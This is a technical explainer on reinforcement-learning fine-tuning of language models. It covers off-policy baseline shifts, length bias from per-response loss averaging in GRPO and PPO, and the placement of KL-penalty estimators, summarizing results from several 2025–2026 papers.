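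If each round of training collects new data from the current policy, a baseline below the average reward improves the expected reward every round. A sufficiently low baseline also ensures that training eventually finds the best response, but a very low one slows progress.

Arnal and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH set of competition problems. They sampled eight responses per problem, gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and updated the model that generated the responses only every 250 steps. The baseline was the group mean plus a shift δV. Accuracy tended to improve as δV rose from −0.5 toward zero, but training collapsed at zero and above, including in all seven runs with δV = 0. Training remained stable at δV = −0.1. Results with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supported the same conclusion.

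The recommended shift of −0.1 is meant for rewards of +1 and −1. For rewards of 1 and 0, which are half as far apart, the equivalent shift is −0.05. When all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, the −0.1 shift gives each an advantage of +0.1, so training reinforces all the wrong answers.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a success rate p and a baseline shift δ, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the advantages as 1 − p − δ for a correct answer and −(p + δ) for a wrong one. At p = 0.5, setting δ to −0.1 changes the advantages from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.6 and −0.4. This is the same as multiplying the negative advantages by two thirds, apart from a larger step size. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) likewise describes lowering the baseline and shrinking negative advantages as closely related when rewards are binary. However, the equivalent multiplier depends on p, so a single multiplier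 can't reproduce a fixed shift across prompts with different success rates.

### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) address the same instability in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* by changing the weights instead of the baseline. Without weights, training can always improve the objective by making an old bad response less likely, because −log π grows without limit as the probability falls. The tapered method gives positive responses a weight of 1 and negative responses a weight of π/μ, capped at 1, so a bad response that has become a tenth as likely as it was in the data has a tenth of its original weight. The objective then has an upper bound, and the method needs no KL penalty.

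In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained on GSM8K with 16 sampled solutions per question and rewards of +1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed and produced mostly malformed answers. PPO made little progress because most responses soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, but the tapered method reached the highest accuracy. It also beat training on the correct solutions alone, so the incorrect solutions contained useful information.

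Le Roux and colleagues then varied the baseline c, using the advantage r − c. If a fraction p of the data is correct, the correct responses' share of the total weight, before the taper, is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

Accuracy was highest when this share was about 10 to 20 percent, whether 10 or 50 percent of the actual data was correct. It fell markedly when the share rose above 50 percent.

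This appears to contradict Arnal and colleagues. A baseline equal to the average reward, 2p − 1, makes the share exactly 50 percent, so their advice to stay below the average means keeping the share above 50 percent, where the tapered method did worse. The taper probably explains the difference, because it makes the push against bad responses fade. Without it, extra weight on those responses keeps lowering their probabilities and eventually damages the model. A baseline that works for one method may therefore work badly for the other.

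The papers also write their shifts differently:

| Source | Advantage | Change that pulls toward the data |
|---|---|---|
| Offset added to the reward | r + c | Raise c |
| Arnal and colleagues | r − (group mean + δV) | Lower δV |
| Le Roux and colleagues | r − c | Lower c |
| Cao and colleagues | return − (group mean − δ) | Raise δ |

Arnal and Le Roux agree on the sign, but Arnal measures the baseline relative to the average reward, while Le Roux uses zero to mean no baseline. If only 10 percent of the answers are correct, the average reward is −0.8. Le Roux's c = −0.5 then pulls the model toward the data more than having no baseline would, but it equals Arnal's δV = +0.3, which is in the range where training without a taper collapsed.

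### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

Cao and colleagues ask when an update computed from old data would leave the best policy where it is. They consider updates of the form

E_μ[ω(y) A(y) ∇log π(y|x)]

where ω(y) is a weight and A(y) is the advantage, with or without a KL penalty inside it. Their Proposition 1 shows that without a KL penalty, ω must be proportional to the importance weight π*/μ at the optimum, except on responses whose reward equals the baseline. With a KL penalty there is a second possibility, in which the baseline equals the optimal soft value, their name for the best achievable J, β log Z(x).

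The second possibility exists because of what happens to the KL-regularized return, which is the reward minus the KL term for a single response:

R(y) = r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

When π is the target policy, every response has the same return, R(y) = β log Z(x), by the earlier formula for a reward in terms of its target. This value is 0.717 in the three-response example. If one response had a higher return than the others, moving some probability to it would increase J, so π would not be optimal.

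Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proved in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that the returns are all equal at the target. Each return here is 0.717, so their average is also 0.717 whichever model generated the responses. Subtracting the group mean therefore makes every advantage zero, and the update is zero even without importance weights.

The proof that there are only two possibilities is short if every response has its own score. The update is zero only if μ(y)ω(y)A(y) = mπ(y) for some number m that doesn't depend on y. At the target with a KL penalty, A(y) equals β log Z(x) minus the baseline for every response. If that value is not zero, dividing by it shows that ω must be proportional to π*/μ. If it is zero, the baseline must be β log Z(x). Cao and colleagues extend the argument to tokens by applying it to each partial response.

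This second route depends on where the KL penalty enters the update. In a small test by Tang and colleagues with data from the reference policy, a program that included the penalty in the return reached the target, but one that added the gradient of the KL divergence separately generally did not. The route also generally fails for agents whose tools return random results, because two runs with the same actions can have different returns.

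### A lower baseline as pessimism

A stationary target does not guarantee that training will reach it from limited data. Suppose the data contain A and C but never B. Making the returns of A and C equal fixes their odds at about 3 to 1, but B's probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. Even if B were a terrible response, its probability could rise without increasing the loss.

Lowering the group-mean baseline by δ adds δE_μ[log π] to the objective, which rewards the model for keeping its probability on responses in the data. B's probability then falls toward zero. This is harmful in this example because B is correct, but it is sensible when nothing is known about B. Researchers who study learning from fixed data call this precaution pessimism.

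When the data include every response, setting the shifted update to zero gives

r(x,y) − δ π(y|x)/μ(y|x) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = constant

This is the condition for the target policy, but with the reward reduced by δπ/μ. A response that is five times as common under the new policy as in the data has its reward reduced by 5δ. Even with complete data from the reference policy, a shift of δ = 0.1 raises the wrong answer's probability in the three-response example from 0.119 to 0.152.

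Cao and colleagues show that the shifted method is equivalent to a game in which an adversary picks an unfavorable reward model, with a penalty for disagreeing with the data, and the policy is optimized against that choice. With the shift, their performance guarantee requires data that cover only the policy used for comparison, rather than every policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that blending two available policies always gives another available policy, which may not hold for models that generate text token by token.

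They tested the prediction on a small artificial task with six binary choices, or 64 possible responses. The data came from a policy that made the better choice 97 percent of the time, in 128 groups of eight responses. The table gives the median shortfall from the best possible J:

| Baseline shift δ | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.366 |
| 0.0039 | 0.00269 |
| 0.0387 (set by the theory) | 0.00024 |
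| 0.309 | 0.00406 |
| 3.87 | 0.0425 |
| Imitation of the data only | 0.0574 |

Even a tiny shift removed most of the error, because it was enough to determine what the data did not. In a related test where the worse choice appeared only 0.1 percent of the time, adding data without a shift left the shortfall near 1.5, even with a million groups.

Pessimism stopped helping when the target policy often made choices that were rare in the data. With β = 1.6, the target policy made the worse choice 22 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the policy that generated the data. The shortfall was 0.769 with the shift and 0.782 without it.

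## How loss averaging turns reward offsets into length changes

The proof that a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged assumes that the training program sums the contributions of all the tokens in a response. Many programs average them instead, dividing each response's loss by its number of tokens. A baseline, or any other constant in the advantage, then affects how long the model's responses become.

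### Dividing each response's loss by its length

Without the division, the program multiplies ∇log π(y|x) by the advantage A(y). With it, the multiplier is A(y)/|y|. If every advantage rises by c, the expected gradient gains the term

E[ (c/|y|) ∇log π(y|x) ] = c ∇E[1/|y|]

This is the policy-gradient identity with 1/|y| in place of the reward. The offset therefore acts like an extra reward of c/|y| for each response, which favors short responses when c is positive and long ones when c is negative.

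In the three-response example with a baseline of 0.5, the advantages are +0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for C. Dividing by lengths of 10, 40 and 20 gives weights of 0.05 for A, 0.0125 for B and −0.025 for C, so A gets four times the weight of B although both are correct. The next table shows the expected gradient for each response's score at the reference policy. The rows that use length division are multiplied by 24, the average length, so that they can be compared with the first row.

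| Loss | Baseline | A (correct, 10 tokens) | B (correct, 40 tokens) | C (wrong, 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided by length | Any | +0.100 | +0.150 | −0.250 |
| Divided by length | 0 | +0.348 | −0.018 | −0.330 |
| Divided by length | 0.5 | +0.234 | +0.081 | −0.315 |
| Divided by length | 1 | +0.120 | +0.180 | −0.300 |
| Divided by length | 2 | −0.108 | +0.378 | −0.270 |

Answers A and B are both correct, but training lowers B's score when there is no baseline, because B is long, and lowers A's score when the baseline is 2, because A is short.

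The effect on average length has a simple form if each small step changes every response's log-probability in proportion to its weight, apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The natural policy gradient moves an unrestricted model in this way. Average length then changes at a rate equal to the covariance between length and weight. For an offset, the weight is c/|y| and the rate is

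c × (1 − E[|y|] E[1/|y|])

The product of the two averages is 1 if all responses have the same length and greater than 1 otherwise. In the example it is 24 × 0.0525 = 1.26. A positive offset therefore shortens the average response, and a negative one lengthens it.

As with old data, subtracting the group's mean reward removes a reward offset, but using a fixed baseline or a critic that has not yet learned to predict the offset does not. For old data, Arnal and colleagues recommend shifting the baseline by −0.1. This adds 0.1 to every advantage, so it would also favor short responses in a program that divides each response's loss by its length.

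### The bias in GRPO and in PPO code

GRPO, in its original form, averages the loss over each response's tokens. Its advantages sum to zero within a group, so there is no overall offset, but every correct response has a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the averaging therefore reinforces short correct responses more strongly than long ones and penalizes long wrong responses less than short ones, so the model comes to prefer long wrong answers to short ones.

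The preference for shorter correct answers can be large. Suppose GRPO trains on the three-response example without a KL penalty, in the small steps described above, until the wrong answer disappears. If the program divides every response's loss by the same constant, A and B keep their original odds, and A makes up 40 percent of the answers. If it uses the same reward but divides each response's loss by that response's own length, A ends up at about 64 percent, and the average length is about 21 tokens instead of 28.

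Liu, Chen and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, including the widely used libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. All five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that the practice comes from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length blocks. Averaging over a block divides the loss by a constant, but the same code divides by a varying number when responses differ in length.

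Their correction, Dr. GRPO, replaces the response length with a constant, such as the token limit, and drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH problems with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward's improvement slowed, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO had similar accuracy, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. The same difference in length appeared with a Llama model that had extra mathematical pretraining.

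Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of dividing by length. All responses in a group share the same standard deviation, so dividing by it cannot favor long or short responses to one prompt. It does change how much each prompt counts, which could affect length indirectly. Responses still grew longer under Dr. GRPO, so dividing by length does not account for all of the lengthening in such training.

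### Constant and shared divisors

DAPO, a GRPO variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The next table shows how each choice affects the earlier group of A, B, C and C, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Each entry is the weight on ∇log π(y|x) for one response.

| Divisor | A (10 tokens) | B (40 tokens) | Each C (20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own length, then the group size of 4 | +0.0125 | +0.0031 | −0.0063 |
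| The group's 90 tokens | +0.0056 | +0.0056 | −0.0056 |
| A constant of 50, then the group size of 4 | +0.0025 | +0.0025 | −0.0025 |

A constant restores the ordinary policy gradient, and its value only affects the step size. The group total also treats A and B alike, but it varies from one sample to the next. By the same identity as before, adding c to every advantage in a group of G responses contributes

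c ∇E[ 1/(|y₁| + … + |y_G|) ]

An offset therefore still affects length. If lengths vary only moderately, the effect is roughly 1/G as strong as when each response's loss is divided by its own length, or about a sixteenth as strong for groups of 16. Dividing by each group's total also makes prompts with long responses count for less. Some programs divide by the total for a whole batch instead, which makes both effects much smaller.

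*DAPO* (2025) justifies the change by arguing that averaging within each response teaches the model too little from long, high-quality solutions and does too little to suppress the gibberish and repetition common in very long responses. In the paper's experiments, the original averaging led to an unhealthy increase in length and randomness. The new divisor made training more stable, but adding it to three other changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition only from 41 to 42 percent.

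Removing the bias does not necessarily produce the response length with the highest accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares models trained using DAPO's divisor with and without explicit length penalties. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged more than 12,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME problems and scored 19.5 percent. With the best penalty, it averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7 percent. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

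### How the final reward fades in long responses

PPO can also favor certain lengths through its critic. PPO's usual weighted sum of critic errors, called generalized advantage estimation (GAE), includes the final reward only in the last error. As noted earlier, a fixed λ of 0.95 therefore gives that reward almost no direct weight on the early tokens of a long response:

| Response length | Weight at first token, λ = 0.95 | Average weight, λ = 0.95 | Length-adaptive λ | Weight at first token, adaptive λ | Average weight, adaptive λ |
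|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.975 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 0 | 0.02 | 0.9975 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 0 | 0.002 | 0.99975 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

If the critic is accurate, this does no harm, because its predictions change as soon as a token improves or worsens the chance of success. If the critic is wrong, even by a constant, the model can learn to write longer or shorter responses, whatever the divisor. This happens because λ discounts the critic's final error in the same way that γ discounts a reward. Suppose that λ is 0.95 and every response earns −0.5, but the critic still predicts 0 for all partial responses. The end token then has an advantage of −0.5, while a token with ten more to follow has an advantage of −0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about −0.30. Continuing looks better than stopping, so responses grow longer. If every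 response earns +0.5 instead, stopping looks better, so responses get shorter.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that PPO fails on long reasoning tasks when λ = 0.95 and the critic starts as a copy of a reward model. Output length collapses first, which the paper identifies as the root cause of the fall in performance. According to *VAPO* (2025), a paper on a PPO variant for reasoning models, such a critic scores incomplete text too low, so the advantages are too high. A positive error in the advantages favors short responses both through λ and through the division by length that *VAPO* describes as earlier practice. This fits the collapse, although a critic's errors can also vary with position, which a single offset does not capture.

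*VAPO* combines several remedies. It trains the critic before the policy starts to change, and it uses λ = 1 to compute the critic's own targets, so that the final reward reaches every token. For the policy's advantages, it makes λ depend on length. The weights λⁿ add up to about 1/(1 − λ), and setting this sum equal to α|y|, for a chosen constant α, gives

λ = 1 − 1/(α|y|)

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) note in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that the weight at the first token is close to exp(−1/α) at every length. The table uses α = 0.4, so this weight is about 0.08.

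Qi and colleagues compared λ settings by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems it could already solve at least sometimes. A fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems declined after an early peak. A fixed λ of 1 avoided the decline but raised the reward more slowly. Length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. They measured reward and accuracy, so the comparison does not show how adaptive λ affected response length.

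Adaptive λ cannot remove the bias caused by dividing by length, because that division comes after the advantage calculation. *VAPO* therefore also gives every token in a batch the same weight.

Many PPO programs also introduce an offset at a later step, when they normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation before each update. Qi and colleagues warn that the subtraction can turn a small positive advantage negative. In a program that also divides by length, subtracting a positive mean would favor long responses. When Qi and colleagues removed the whole normalization, training reward stayed about the same and accuracy on the AIME problems improved.

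### Training on problems the model cannot solve

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) reports an experiment that nearly isolates the effect of an offset. The researchers used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had consistently failed to solve, even with extensive sampling. Every response therefore earned −0.5. A constant reward is a pure prompt offset, so its exact policy gradient is zero, but the model's responses still grew longer as the loss fell.

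The researchers treat this correlation as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives length. However, the loss would also shrink toward zero as the critic learned to predict −0.5, whatever happened to length. The constant reward is better evidence, because it cannot have favored long responses. Most likely, the critic's predictions were too high, which made the advantages negative. When advantages are negative, both λ and the division by length favor longer responses. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this error persists because a penalty keeps the critic's predictions close to its earlier ones, so they settle between zero and the true reward.

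They also prove a theorem about the size of the loss. Let T be the response length and R the critic's last error, the reward minus its final prediction. If λ is below 1, the average loss per token is proportional to

−R / [T(1 − λ)]

plus an error term. With R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the main term is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000, so longer wrong responses have a smaller loss. When R is positive, shorter responses have the lower loss.

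The theorem is weaker than this suggests, because its error term can be as large as ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest change in the critic's prediction between neighboring tokens. For a 10,000-token response with R = −0.5, the main term is guaranteed to exceed the error term only if ε is below 0.00005, and few critics are likely to have predictions that change so little. The theorem also compares the loss of responses with different lengths, whereas training follows the gradient of the loss on responses the model has already written. At λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on length, but dividing by length still biases the gradient.

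Fatemi and colleagues expect training to shorten responses when some of them are correct. They trained the same model with PPO on eight MATH problems, and its average response on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 81.0 percent. On science and engineering questions, responses also got shorter, and accuracy rose from 40.6 to 53.1 percent. These results fit the theory but have a simpler explanation. Before training, the model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, so any method that made correct answers more common would probably have shortened the average.

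GRPO had a different outcome on four unsolved olympiad problems. All responses in each group had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. Fatemi and colleagues report that the model quickly converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, although the caption of their plot mentions only the minimum response length. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. But the reference policy has zero divergence from itself at any response length, so an exact penalty would not change a model that starts there. The more likely cause is how the program estimated the penalty or how the optimizer handled very small gradients.

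In GRPO, groups in which every response has zero advantage are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. For more than half of the problems, all eight responses earned the same reward. GRPO's reward term has no effect on length for such problems. PPO can still lengthen responses to unsolvable problems if its critic has not learned the reward.

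Mu and colleagues also trained models with GRPO after removing all the correct or all the wrong responses from each update. Removing the correct ones leaves only negative advantages, which should favor longer responses. A limit of 8,192 tokens lowered the 2024 AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong responses by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for one trained only on correct responses. This difference fits the expected bias, but the evidence is indirect, and the researchers attribute the difference to how well each model fits the training data.

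### What separates the competing accounts

Fatemi and colleagues object to the explanation by Liu, Chen and colleagues because a longer response adds terms to the numerator of the loss as well as to the denominator. It does, and the loss for a freshly sampled response is about the same at any length. But the bias remains, because the added terms are already part of ∇log π(y|x), which has one term per token, and the expected gradient is still that of E[A/|y|], with the baseline held fixed.

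The two papers mostly agree about the direction of the effect. Fatemi and colleagues also conclude that GRPO favors longer responses when advantages are negative and shorter ones when they are positive. Their proof that the shorter of two correct responses is usually reinforced more strongly relies on the same division by length. Fatemi and colleagues prefer a different remedy, PPO with λ below 1, and warn that removing the length from the denominator makes the loss thousands of times larger. This increase does not occur if a suitable constant replaces the length, as in Dr. GRPO.

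Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO lengthens responses because it both gives every token the same advantage and divides by length. This bias appears only after the division. With a single reward at the end and no discount, every token has the same future reward, so equal advantages alone reproduce the ordinary policy gradient exactly.

The size of the effect in GRPO is less clear. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider it small because correct and wrong responses generally make balanced contributions to each update. The covariance rule shows when this holds. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the average length changes at these rates:

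- With a constant divisor: p(1 − p) × (average length of correct responses − average length of wrong responses)
- With division by each response's own length: p(1 − p) × (average length of all responses) × (average of 1/|y| for wrong responses − average of 1/|y| for correct responses)

If correct and wrong responses have the same mix of lengths, both rates are zero. Dividing by length then shortens the correct responses and lengthens the wrong ones by amounts that cancel in the overall average. Average length can therefore change little even when wrong answers become longer, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found.

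Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that this balance fails in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO calculates one probability ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, which puts a factor of 1/|y| in the gradient. Clipping whole responses removes many more tokens from the update. Engineers also commonly set the upper clipping limit wider than the lower one, so clipping discards more wrong responses than correct ones. The remaining advantages are positive on average, which acts like a positive offset and shortens responses.

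Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 2,611 tokens on validation problems after training with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was 11.8 percent with GSPO and 14.7 percent with LUSPO. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 6,757 tokens with GSPO and 11,014 with LUSPO, and its accuracy was 76.7 and 83.6 percent, respectively. The evidence that the effect is small in GRPO is weaker, because the researchers did not train GRPO with and without the division. Length also depended on the training data, since a vision-language model's responses collapsed in length under GSPO on one dataset but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems.

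Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, argue that GRPO merely amplifies whatever link between length and correctness already exists. They measure the pressure toward longer responses by adding the advantages of all tokens except end tokens and subtracting those of the end tokens. For N responses whose rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the result is

Nσ × (average length of correct responses − average length of wrong responses)

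For the group of A, B, C and C, this is 4 × 0.5 × (25 − 20) = 10, which favors longer responses. The formula has the same sign as the rate for a constant divisor and makes the same assumption. Han and colleagues use DAPO's token weighting, so their conclusion does not cover GRPO's original averaging. In the full three-response example, a constant divisor lengthens responses at first, because correct answers average 28 tokens and the wrong one has 20. GRPO's original averaging, which divides by each response's own length, shortens them because most of the weight goes to A.

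Han and colleagues also assume that advantages average zero and that every response contains an end token. GSPO's clipping and PPO's critic errors violate the first assumption, and token limits violate the second. The accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to, since Liu, Chen and colleagues are right about dividing each response's loss separately, and Han and colleagues are right about using a shared divisor when advantages average zero. The results of Fatemi and colleagues and of Liu, Yin and colleagues concern training in which advantages probably did not average zero.

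Han and colleagues' method, also called Cliff, changes this balance within wrong responses. A second model finds the first mistake, and the tokens before it receive a higher advantage than the tokens after it. When the tokens before the mistake got the full advantage of a correct answer, before a final recentering, responses averaged 1,959 tokens and mathematics accuracy averaged 64.0 percent. When they got zero advantage instead, the averages were 1,506 tokens and 65.7 percent. With standard GRPO, they were 1,279 tokens and 61.7 percent. The researchers suspect that the larger advantage encouraged the model to delay difficult steps by writing more correct but unhelpful text. To prevent a similar incentive at the token limit, they treat an unfinished response as wrong from its first token.

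## How the KL penalty is estimated, placed and scaled

The earlier results about target policies assume that training maximizes the expected reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), but many programs optimize something else. They estimate the divergence from sampled responses, and an estimate that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. Many also rescale the reward without rescaling the penalty, so the effective β differs from the one in the configuration file.

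### Two estimators in two places

For a response y sampled from the current model, let w = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). The two most common estimators of the divergence are

K1 = −log w

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log-ratio whose average is the KL divergence. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. This term averages zero because the reference probabilities sum to one, so both estimators have the correct average. Programmers often choose K3 because it is never negative and usually less noisy.

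A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The gradient of an estimator's average has two parts:

∇E[K] = E[K ∇log π(y|x)] + E[∇K]

Putting the estimator in the reward produces only the first part, and putting it in the loss produces only the second, so either placement is correct only if the part it leaves out is zero.

The gradient of K1 is ∇log π(y|x), which averages zero. K1 in the reward therefore gives the exact gradient, provided that the responses come from the current model. K1 in the loss gives no penalty at all, only noise. The gradient of K3 is (1 − w)∇log π(y|x), and its average is

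E[∇K3] = −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which most researchers call the forward KL. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). Using K3 in the reward gives the reverse KL's gradient minus the forward KL's gradient.

For the three-response example with β = 0.5, the four combinations lead to different policies:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient of the penalty | Final probability of the wrong answer |
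|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.119 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.191 |

Putting K3 in the reward is worse than using no penalty. At the target policy, the wrong answer C is about a quarter as likely as under the reference policy, and a working penalty should resist any further fall. K1 is −1.43 for C, so subtracting it raises C's reward. K3 is +1.76 for C and only 0.13 for A and B, so subtracting it lowers C's reward the most and makes C even rarer. The corresponding objective includes +β KL(π_ref‖π), which grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum.

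One simple repair is to add K3 to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. Another is to use the squared estimator K2 = ½(log w)². Its average does not equal the divergence, but Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating it gives the correct gradient.

This analysis treats a response as a single action, but most programs estimate the penalty at each token. K1 in the reward remains exact if the program sums the token values. A penalty in the loss is no longer exact, because differentiating each token's term separately ignores that token's effect on later penalties. With K3, the result is the gradient of a forward KL at each token, averaged over text generated by the current model. Tang and Munos note that this is not the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole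 responses.

### The reward change that links forward and reverse KL

If training penalizes the forward KL between whole responses, the optimum is

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Tang and Munos trained a policy with K3 in the loss on artificial problems with 100 possible responses, and it converged to this optimum instead of the usual target.

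Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the reward that would lead reverse-KL training to the same policy:

r̃ = −β log(λ − r) + constant

They prove that this function is increasing and convex, so it preserves the order of the rewards but widens the gaps near the top. For example, if three responses have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and β = 0.5, reverse-KL training would need rewards of 0.95, 0.28 and 0 to match forward-KL training on the original rewards. The inverse function, r_fwd = λ − βZ exp(−r/β), is concave and compresses high rewards.

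With only two reward levels, the mapping shifts and rescales the reward, which is equivalent to changing β. In the original three-response example, a reward of 1 becomes 0.72, so the forward penalty acts like a reverse penalty with β = 0.69. On a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly only 2 percent of the time, a reward of 1 becomes 1.98, equivalent to β = 0.25. Forward-KL training would raise the success rate on that prompt to 52 percent, while reverse-KL training would raise it to 13 percent. Because λ depends on the reference probabilities and on all the rewards for a prompt, no single function of the reward can convert between forward-KL and reverse-KL training on every prompt.

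With a forward penalty, a prompt offset still leaves the optimum unchanged because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward, and doubling the reward still has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. But the odds between two responses no longer depend only on the difference in their rewards, because λ also depends on the other responses. DPO's derivation no longer applies either, because it uses the reverse-KL formula.

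### Evidence from training runs

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss. They started with a toy model that generates binary sequences, where the chance of the next 1 depends on how many 1s came before. The model has only two parameters, so they could calculate the exact gradient and compare it with estimates from batches of 1,000 sequences. In the reward, K1 had little bias and K3 had the most of any combination. K1 in the loss had relatively low variance but a large bias.

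They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used a leave-one-out baseline and did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so normalization did not complicate the comparison.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. K1 in the loss was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, it was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's descriptions of the run at 0.1 conflict. The stable Qwen runs performed about the same as training with no penalty, which is expected because the penalty's gradient averages to zero. The instability probably comes from noise, which grows with β.

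K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so an increase from 50 to 53 percent accuracy would count as a 6 percent gain. In a further test with Qwen, putting K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat putting it in the loss alone. This suggests that the missing part of the gradient, rather than K3 itself, caused the difference.

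Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. The evidence for avoiding K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward is strong, because it comes from both theory and experiments. The evidence against K3 in the loss is weaker, because the same β does not give forward and reverse penalties the same strength. Raising β lowered accuracy in these experiments, so a difference in strength could account for part of the accuracy gap. Tang and Munos instead compared models at equal divergence from the reference policy. They found that K3 in the loss and the correct gradient earned similar rewards when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH.

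The choice mattered more when the two policies were far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model toward a 70-billion-parameter one using only the KL term. Using K3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Including each token's effect on later penalties reduced it faster.

Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which an older version of the model writes the responses. In this setting, all four combinations have biased gradients. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of delay with β = 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and K1 in the reward again produced the more accurate model on every test. A penalty with a biased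 gradient can therefore still be useful when training on old data.

For reasoning models, Zhang and Ba recommend putting the penalty in the loss rather than the reward. K1 in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it, which they argue is unhelpful in long responses with reliable rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method that penalizes whole responses, averaged 10.6 percent accuracy, compared with 31.2 percent for GRPO with a token penalty in the loss. A version of GRPO whose reference policy slowly follows the trained model, as WARP's does, scored 34.8 percent. Because WARP is a separate method, differences other than the penalty could have contributed to the gap.

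Their other results suggest that forward KL is not inherently inferior. When they reduced the noise in the penalty by calculating it exactly for the most likely tokens, forward KL averaged 42.3 percent and reverse KL 36.4 percent. Adding a term that encourages more varied output raised reverse KL to 42.5 percent. So, at least on this task, an accurate gradient for forward KL can work better than one for reverse KL, the intended divergence.

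### Dividing the reward before or after subtracting the penalty

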